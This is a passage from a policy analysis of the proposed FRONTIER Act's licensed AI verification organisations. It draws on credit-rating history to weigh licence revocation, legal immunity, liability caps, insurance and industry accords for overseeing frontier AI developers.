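The licensing test is better than the one the SEC used. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval, but it doesn't already have to be well known. Approving methods also gives the government the control over quality that Congress denied the SEC in 2006. But the department would share the blame if it approved a method that later missed a disaster, and it might be slow to admit the failure.

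The department must revoke an IVO's licence if models it has verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason, which NRSROs lacked, to look hard for problems. The exception also encourages defensive reports. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses is more likely to have mentioned the one that causes trouble, but the developer may not be able to tell which five matter.

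Revocation may also be too drastic to use. No large credit agency lost its recognition after 2008. The SEC's toughest penalty of this kind came in 2015, when S&P agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. If two IVOs served all the very large developers, revoking one licence would leave several companies without the assessor the law required. Officials would therefore have a strong reason to conclude that the IVO was not to blame for the failure. A power to suspend an IVO from one kind of work, or to bar it from taking new clients, would be easier to use.

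Two other provisions address problems that regulators neglected in credit ratings. The department can order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as the colleges in Gujarat re-measured pollution. The Government Accountability Office would also report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to new entrants, and threats to their independence. If its first report found that two organisations did nearly all the work, Congress would know before that concentration became entrenched. But the office can only advise, and it did not change the credit rating market despite finding many problems there.

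### Certificates that bring legal protection

Other proposals would reward a good result directly. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Its original version would have given the developer of a certified model a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the bill, which died in the state senate.

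Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a similar bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could choose to seek certification from a government-authorised private body, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The proposal is attractive because developers would volunteer for scrutiny without a mandate from Congress, and private bodies could update their standards faster than a regulator could.

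But this bargain gives a certificate the same kind of value as a regulatory licence. Suppose a developer expects to pay $200 million a year in damages and certification would halve that. A certificate is then worth $100 million a year to the developer even if no customer trusts it. A certifier that passed everyone and charged $5 million would be offering an excellent deal, and a strict competitor would struggle to find clients. In Opp, Opp and Harris's model, the agency stops investigating under these conditions. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but it would first need to detect the lax standards, and AI catastrophes are too rare to reveal them quickly.

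Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put more weight on public goals in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy regulation from one of these regulators but can choose which. Competition is supposed to produce cheaper and better methods, and government oversight is supposed to stop the regulators from competing on leniency. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this design. Experience in the credit market suggests that oversight is the difficult part. The SEC had an official list of rating agencies for more than thirty years and barely supervised them.

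The FRONTIER Act uses assessments differently from SB 813. An IVO's report informs a decision that the Commerce Secretary makes and must defend in public, and the Secretary can weigh the report against classified intelligence or a government test. A favourable report does not protect the developer from lawsuits, though the bill does shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits. By contrast, when a certificate triggers a legal benefit, the developer gets the benefit whether or not officials agree with the grade.

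Leaving the decision to officials has drawbacks too. A minister may favour a national champion or punish a company that has criticised the government, and developers can't plan for decisions they can't predict. The bill limits this danger by requiring written reasons and allowing appeals. It would also become the only legal way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary could still ignore an alarming report without having to explain why.

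### State laws

Connecticut has enacted its pilot for up to five IVOs, the first real test of whether licensed organisations compete by being thorough or by being easy to please. To find out, the state would need to record which organisations each developer approached and how often each organisation reported serious problems. If it recorded only successful verifications, it would miss developers shopping for a lenient verifier, as ratings shopping went unseen in the mortgage market.

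California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, rely mainly on disclosure. They require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California also requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none must say so. Because neither law depends on a private grade, a downgrade would not suddenly change a developer's legal obligations.

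New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits, though its law covers employers, not developers. Since July 2023, employers there that use automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others probably didn't use such tools, but the law leaves employers a lot of discretion to decide that it doesn't apply to them, and an audit requirement achieves little when companies have that discretion.

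The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by using revenue, spending and computing power to decide which developers it covers. It would also stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on developers for catastrophic risks. A voluntary state pilot might survive, but a state could not require stricter verification than Congress did. In 2008, New York's attorney general tried a better system for credit agencies' fees, but no state could do the same for AI developers if the federal licensing system turned out to be weak.

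### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

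In early December the companies agreed to a schedule. By 31 December they are to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

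Hiring an auditor by the end of the year is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence of safety. Desai notes that accountants can now examine a company's controls and its AI agents together, with technical tests repeated every quarter. That could be useful for business software, but it wouldn't show the public whether a developer could contain its most capable internal models.

Under the accord, a company loses nothing by law if its auditor is critical, but the accord's wording could still shape later legislation. The SEC's 1975 label began as a detail of one capital rule and spread because other rule-makers found it convenient. If Congress wrote "independent external auditor" into law without defining independence, the firms that the companies had hired in December 2026 would have a head start in becoming the recognised providers.

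### What the developers want

OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside reviews, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support helps the bill's sponsors, but OpenAI would also benefit from a single national standard instead of differing state laws. Moody's and S&P likewise had little reason to object when regulators required the use of their ratings, though they benefited as the raters, while OpenAI would be one of the companies reviewed.

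*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outside teams to have "employee-like access" to AI companies so they can check whether developers keep their safety commitments. That would give assessors far better evidence than most have now. The proposal would work whether or not developers gained a legal benefit from passing an assessment.

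Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which, under the SEC's supervision, writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Rubio-Licht reported in mid-September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release.

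A body like FINRA would prevent developers from shopping for a favorable assessor, because there would be only one. It could also punish a developer directly, without waiting for customers to react to a grade. But its members would fund it and might gain influence over its rules, and no competing body would expose its mistakes. It would also have only about five leading companies as members, so a threat to expel one would be hard to believe.

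### The case for giving assessments legal weight

Supporters of these laws can fairly reply that raters without legal backing get ignored, and there is little sign that anyone acts on the AI Safety Index. In Gujarat, more accurate audits reduced pollution mostly at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants repairs to be mandatory and it to be clear who is responsible for making them.

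A purely advisory system can also fail because the government lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the federal testing centre, must evaluate models before release but can't block them. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would work only if CAISI had the capacity to finish on time. The institute adds that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

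These arguments justify giving ratings legal weight, but they don't require the law to reward a good grade. A law can compel a developer to open its records, cooperate with an assessor, publish the result, and repair a serious fault or explain why it won't. None of these duties gives a developer with a favourable verdict an advantage in court or cheaper capital. The FRONTIER Act imposes most of them, but its main gap is that it sets no penalty for leaving a known fault unrepaired. Congress could fix this by letting the department order specific repairs and fine a developer that missed the deadline.

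Even so, banks, insurers and government buyers could add their own rewards later. Many investment funds kept rating thresholds in their mandates after regulators removed them from the rules. If the FRONTIER Act passed, thousands of contracts might allow a customer to leave as soon as an IVO found a developer's safeguards unacceptable. One borderline judgment could cost the developer much of its revenue in a week, and the IVO would know this when it wrote its report. Contracts would be safer if they gave the developer at least 21 days to respond, so that customers could read the IVO's opinion of the proposed repairs before deciding whether to leave.

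## Legal liability for wrong ratings

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, even those caused by dangerous models they wrongly approved. Credit agencies had similar protection before 2008, and attempts to remove it provide the best evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits makes ratings more accurate.

### Why credit agencies rarely paid

American courts often treated credit ratings as opinions on matters of public interest, much like newspaper editorials. Where they did, investors had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true, and proof of carelessness was not enough. *Credit Rating Agencies: Regulation and Liability* (Bradshaw 2020) explains that the Supreme Court devised this test for newspapers in 1964.

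In 1993, a Colorado school district hired S&P and Fitch, but not Moody's, to rate its bonds. Moody's published a negative comment on the district's finances anyway while the bonds were on sale. The district claimed that it had to offer buyers a higher interest rate as a result and lost $769,000. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the comment was a protected opinion that nobody could prove false.

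The same defence should protect the AI Safety Index, since anyone can read it and it concerns a public issue. xAI would find it hard to win damages over its F grade. This protection is useful because a small nonprofit might not publish low grades if wealthy companies could easily sue over them.

The defence is weaker when an agency gives its rating to only a few buyers. Bradshaw reports that courts have increasingly rejected it, especially in private sales of securities. In a case brought by Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, a federal judge held in 2012 that investors could sue over ratings as false statements of fact. The parties settled before trial.

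Agencies were also exempt from the liability that securities law places on experts. A company that offers securities to the public must file documents describing them, and investors can sue experts, such as accountants, whose work those documents cite. To avoid liability, an expert whose work proves wrong must show that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe what it said. The company therefore needs the expert's written consent to cite the work. From the early 1980s, SEC Rule 436(g) exempted recognised credit agencies from both the consent requirement and the liability.

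### The agencies refuse to be named

Congress repealed Rule 436(g) in July 2010 as part of Dodd-Frank. The agencies immediately refused to let companies cite their ratings in offering documents. They had threatened to do the same in 1977, when the SEC considered a similar change.

Most companies could leave the ratings out. But SEC rules required sellers of securities backed by loans to disclose any rating on which the sale depended, and they now needed the agencies' consent to do so, which the agencies would not give. Ford's finance arm, which raised money by selling bonds backed by car loans, could not sell new ones. The day after the president signed the law, SEC staff told Ford that for six months they would not recommend enforcement action against it if it left out the ratings. They later extended this relief indefinitely.

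Bradshaw argues that the SEC defied Congress, and that agencies confident in their work would have accepted the risk of being sued. The second point is too harsh. Credit agencies predict the future, whereas accountants mostly check past figures against accounting rules. Even a perfectly accurate agency would see some highly rated bonds default, and might be sued each time.

The episode also showed how much power a few essential suppliers have. If the law required developers to hire an IVO and the only two IVOs refused to work without immunity, the government would have to grant it or suspend the requirement.

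Dodd-Frank was also meant to make private fraud suits easier by letting investors sue an agency that knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a security properly. Bradshaw found that investors brought few cases. Investors also got little help from SEC inspections. The SEC's report for 2019 described a large agency that had asked analysts to promote new products to clients whose debt they rated. The report didn't name the agency, so investors couldn't tell whether they had relied on its ratings.

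### Settlements and an Australian judgment

The largest payments came from government lawsuits. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the US Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations. Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million in a similar settlement in 2017. Both signed statements describing their conduct, but neither admitted breaking the law. California's public pension fund separately recovered $125 million from S&P and $130 million from Moody's.

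These sums were large enough to hurt the agencies, but they came about a decade after the ratings. Moody's payment to the governments was less than 40% of its revenue in 2007 alone. An executive who approved lenient ratings in 2006 could have collected several years of bonuses and left before the company paid anything. The government cases never reached a verdict, so they did not establish how careful an agency has to be.

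An Australian court did address that question. Thirteen local councils, including Bathurst in New South Wales, lost more than 90% of what they had invested in complex notes that the bank ABN AMRO created and S&P rated AAA. S&P had no contract with the councils and argued that its rating was only an opinion.

The Federal Court of Australia ruled against S&P in 2012, and an appeal failed in 2014. The court held that by publishing the rating, S&P had implied that it had reasonable grounds for its opinion and had taken reasonable care, and that neither was true. S&P had used the bank's figure for one crucial assumption, how much the prices behind the notes would fluctuate, without calculating its own. The court made S&P, ABN AMRO and the firm that sold the notes each pay a third of the councils' losses.

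This approach is fairer to forecasters than punishing every wrong prediction, and it would also suit AI raters. Even if a court could not tell whether an evaluator should have foreseen a disaster, it could still ask whether the evaluator ran the tests it described or merely copied the developer's results.

### When liability makes raters too cautious

A rater that is liable only for ratings that are too generous has an incentive to be too harsh. Suppose it loses $2 million in future fees if it fails a safe client, and must pay $18 million in damages if it passes a dangerous one. To minimize its expected cost, it fails any client with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous, because at 10% both mistakes have an expected cost of $1.8 million.

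| Damages for passing a dangerous client | Chance of danger above which the rater fails a client |
|---|---|
| None | It never fails anyone |
| $18 million | 10% |
| $198 million | 1% |

If every client has a 3% chance of being dangerous, the rater passes them all in the first two cases and fails them all in the third. A customer learns nothing from either result. Liability can improve the rating only if the rater can investigate further and tell safe clients from dangerous ones.

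*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found signs that rating agencies became more cautious after the law passed. The agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings on bonds that did not default within a year. Downgrades also moved market prices less than before, which suggests that investors learned less from them. The effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

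The finding about false warnings is weaker evidence of a loss of information than it sounds. Most speculative-grade bonds do not default in any given year, so almost any general tightening of standards will produce more "false" warnings, even if the earlier ratings were too generous, as Becker and Milbourn's results suggest some were. The smaller price movements are better evidence.

A later study is more favourable to the agencies. In *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (2017), deHaan found that corporate ratings performed better after the crisis but that debt markets relied on them less. Investors who distrusted the agencies might have reacted less even to accurate downgrades, which would explain part of what Dimitrov and his co-authors found.

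It is also hard to attribute the change to liability, because Dodd-Frank brought new supervision at the same time, public anger was high, and the SEC had quickly suspended the most threatening new liability. The evidence therefore suggests that legal and public pressure can make raters defensive, but it doesn't show how they would behave if investors could easily sue them.

### What immunity would cover

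The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, avoids this danger by removing almost all liability. If a catastrophic risk from a model materialises, nobody can recover losses under federal or state law from an IVO that assessed the model, provided the IVO had a licence at the time. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct.

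The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other medical products in public health emergencies. An IVO commits wilful misconduct only if it intentionally pursues a wrongful purpose, knows it has no justification, and disregards an obvious risk that is very likely to outweigh any benefit. Recklessness is not enough. Victims must prove misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil cases require.

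A victim would also struggle to get that evidence. They can't demand the IVO's internal documents until a court has rejected any motion to dismiss. The IVO's reports to the Commerce Department can't be obtained through freedom of information requests, so the victim might have only the redacted public version. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the department's rules and recommendations can't be guilty of wilful misconduct.

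Suppose an AI model carries out a cyberattack that destroys $5 billion of property but injures nobody. The property's owners could not recover anything from the IVO, even if it had deliberately lied about the model's safeguards. Prosecutors might still charge the IVO's staff with making false statements to the government, and the owners could sue the developer.

The immunity covers losses from a catastrophe, but apparently not a developer's losses from a false alarm. A developer that lost a large contract after a mistaken warning might sue for negligence or breach of contract, unless its agreement with the IVO ruled that out. An IVO would then face more legal risk from an unnecessary warning than from an undeserved approval. Congress could correct this by protecting honest warnings as well.

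The sponsors have said little about the immunity clause. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the duties of IVOs and the fines for developers but doesn't mention immunity.

State laws could leave victims with even fewer options. AI Frontiers reports that certification under Connecticut's pilot would help developers in court without shielding them completely. If a state gave developers that advantage and also made certifiers immune, a mistaken certificate could weaken a victim's case against the developer and rule out a case against the certifier.

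### Losing a licence instead of a lawsuit

Supporters of the bill rely on the threat of losing a licence. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects IVOs to do rigorous work because the Commerce Department could otherwise put them out of business. Fathom praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

On paper, the licensing rules are much stricter than the liability rules. If a verified model turns out to be unsafe, the IVO loses its licence unless it can show that the developer ignored its advice and that its own methods were not to blame. The department must also revoke a licence if an IVO departs seriously from its approved plan, loses its independence, or uses methods that new technology has made obsolete. The last ground lets officials remove an IVO without finding it at fault.

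An IVO that made $8 million a year and expected to continue for ten years would give up as much as $80 million in profit if it lost its licence. But an IVO that already planned to close would lose very little, and its managers might be able to start again under another name unless the department's rules prevented it. Revocation also does not compensate victims.

The threat of withdrawing recognition depends on officials being willing to act, and they never withdrew it from a large credit agency after 2008. Private plaintiffs can sue without officials' approval, so liability would be most useful when regulators had become too dependent on an IVO, or too closely associated with its methods, to punish it.

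### Could an IVO survive without immunity?

The best argument for immunity is that nobody would do the work without it. An IVO with $20 million of capital could pay only 2% of a $1 billion claim, and a catastrophe could do far more than $1 billion in damage. Insurers might refuse to cover the IVO because they have no record of past catastrophes, and a large accounting firm might decide that a few audit fees weren't worth risking its whole business.

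This is a good reason to limit liability but a weaker reason to abolish it. The IVO in this example can't lose more than its $20 million, whether victims claim $1 billion or $100 billion, so claims beyond $20 million don't make it more careful or give victims more money. Liability for the first $20 million could do both, but the bill removes that liability too. Immunity is worth most to large firms, which could pay more and have more to lose by being careless.

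### The case against strict liability

Strict liability would make a rater pay for harm whether or not it had been careless. Some scholars have proposed it for financial gatekeepers, usually with a cap on damages. It appeals because courts wouldn't have to decide what counts as careful work, and a client couldn't bargain away the rights of outsiders. The rater would include the expected damages in its fee, so riskier clients would pay more.

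Langenbucher argues that legal liability for wrong ratings would work badly for AI. Experts still disagree about basic terms such as "fairness" and "explainability", whereas auditors have settled meanings for terms such as "materiality". Evaluators must also make predictions about new technology, so they will make more mistakes than auditors who apply established rules. If neither evaluators nor their insurers can predict which mistakes will lead to damages, insurance will be expensive and evaluators will recommend precautions that cost more than they are worth.

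She also points out that customers may read a certificate as approval of a whole product even if the evaluator tested only one aspect, such as bias. Strict liability would then punish the evaluator for dangers it wasn't asked to look for and didn't have the access to find. The developer could usually prevent the harm more cheaply than the evaluator could.

Liability also creates a problem when a rater can't tell safe clients from dangerous ones. Suppose the rater's expected damages are $1 million a year for a safe client and $5 million for a dangerous one. With equal numbers of each, the rater must charge every client an extra $3 million a year to cover the damages. Safe clients may then leave because they are covering part of the cost of rating dangerous ones.

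Some of these objections apply less to IVOs. They would have access to unredacted records, their job would cover a developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk, and safe developers could not leave because the law would require them to hire an IVO. Langenbucher's point about unsettled standards still holds, because deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk is even less settled than testing for bias.

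Langenbucher's argument doesn't support near-total immunity either. An evaluator that invents test results has broken a clear standard, even if the science is uncertain. She would rely mainly on accreditation, disclosure of testing methods and independent oversight, which can operate alongside liability for the worst conduct.

### Options between strict liability and immunity

| Design | When the rater pays | Existing example | Main difficulty |
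|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Its careless work caused a loss | The Bathurst case | AI has few agreed standards of careful work |
| Capped liability | Its careless work caused a loss, up to a fixed sum | Company auditors in Germany | A low cap may deter very little |
| Liability for gross negligence | It was extremely careless or acted deliberately | Credit agencies in the EU | Outsiders may lack the evidence |
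| Compulsory insurance | Its insurer pays whatever claims the law allows | Certifiers under the EU's AI Act | The policy may exclude the victims |

Germany combines two of these designs. After the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company whose accounts were fraudulent, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability and removed them for gross negligence by auditors of listed companies. But the change helped only the company that had hired the auditor, and Langenbucher notes that it gave outside investors no new right to sue.

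Since 2013, Article 35a of the EU's rating regulation has let investors and issuers claim damages from a credit rating agency that broke one of the regulation's listed rules intentionally or through gross negligence, if the breach affected a rating. An investor must show that it relied on the rating reasonably or with due care. That can be difficult for a bank, because the regulation forbids banks to rely solely on ratings. Reported cases are rare, and results may vary by country because national courts decide what counts as damage and gross negligence.

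A cap on liability can make a catastrophic risk insurable. Suppose an IVO earns $5 million a year from a client and its liability is capped at $50 million, ten times that fee. If there is a 1% chance each year that it must pay the full amount, its expected annual cost is $500,000, a tenth of the fee. Without a cap, the same chance of a $1 billion judgment would raise the expected annual cost to $10 million, twice the fee.

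Compulsory insurance would ensure that the IVO could pay up to the cap, but only if the policy covered claims by the people suing it. The AI Act requires the private bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry insurance. Langenbucher thinks this insurance probably covers claims by the companies they certify but not by the public.

For IVOs, the best combination would be liability for gross negligence, a cap linked to fees, and insurance up to the cap. The liability should cover property damage as well as injuries. An IVO that made an honest mistake after following approved methods would pay nothing, which would reduce the pressure to exaggerate dangers.

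However, the approved methods would have to be demanding. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. According to Langenbucher, victims argued that a surprise inspection or a look at delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to do either and left liability to national law. Germany's top civil court then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU has since required unannounced inspections. An IVO would need a similar duty to check a developer's records and systems without warning, because otherwise it could follow every rule and still miss what the developer was hiding.
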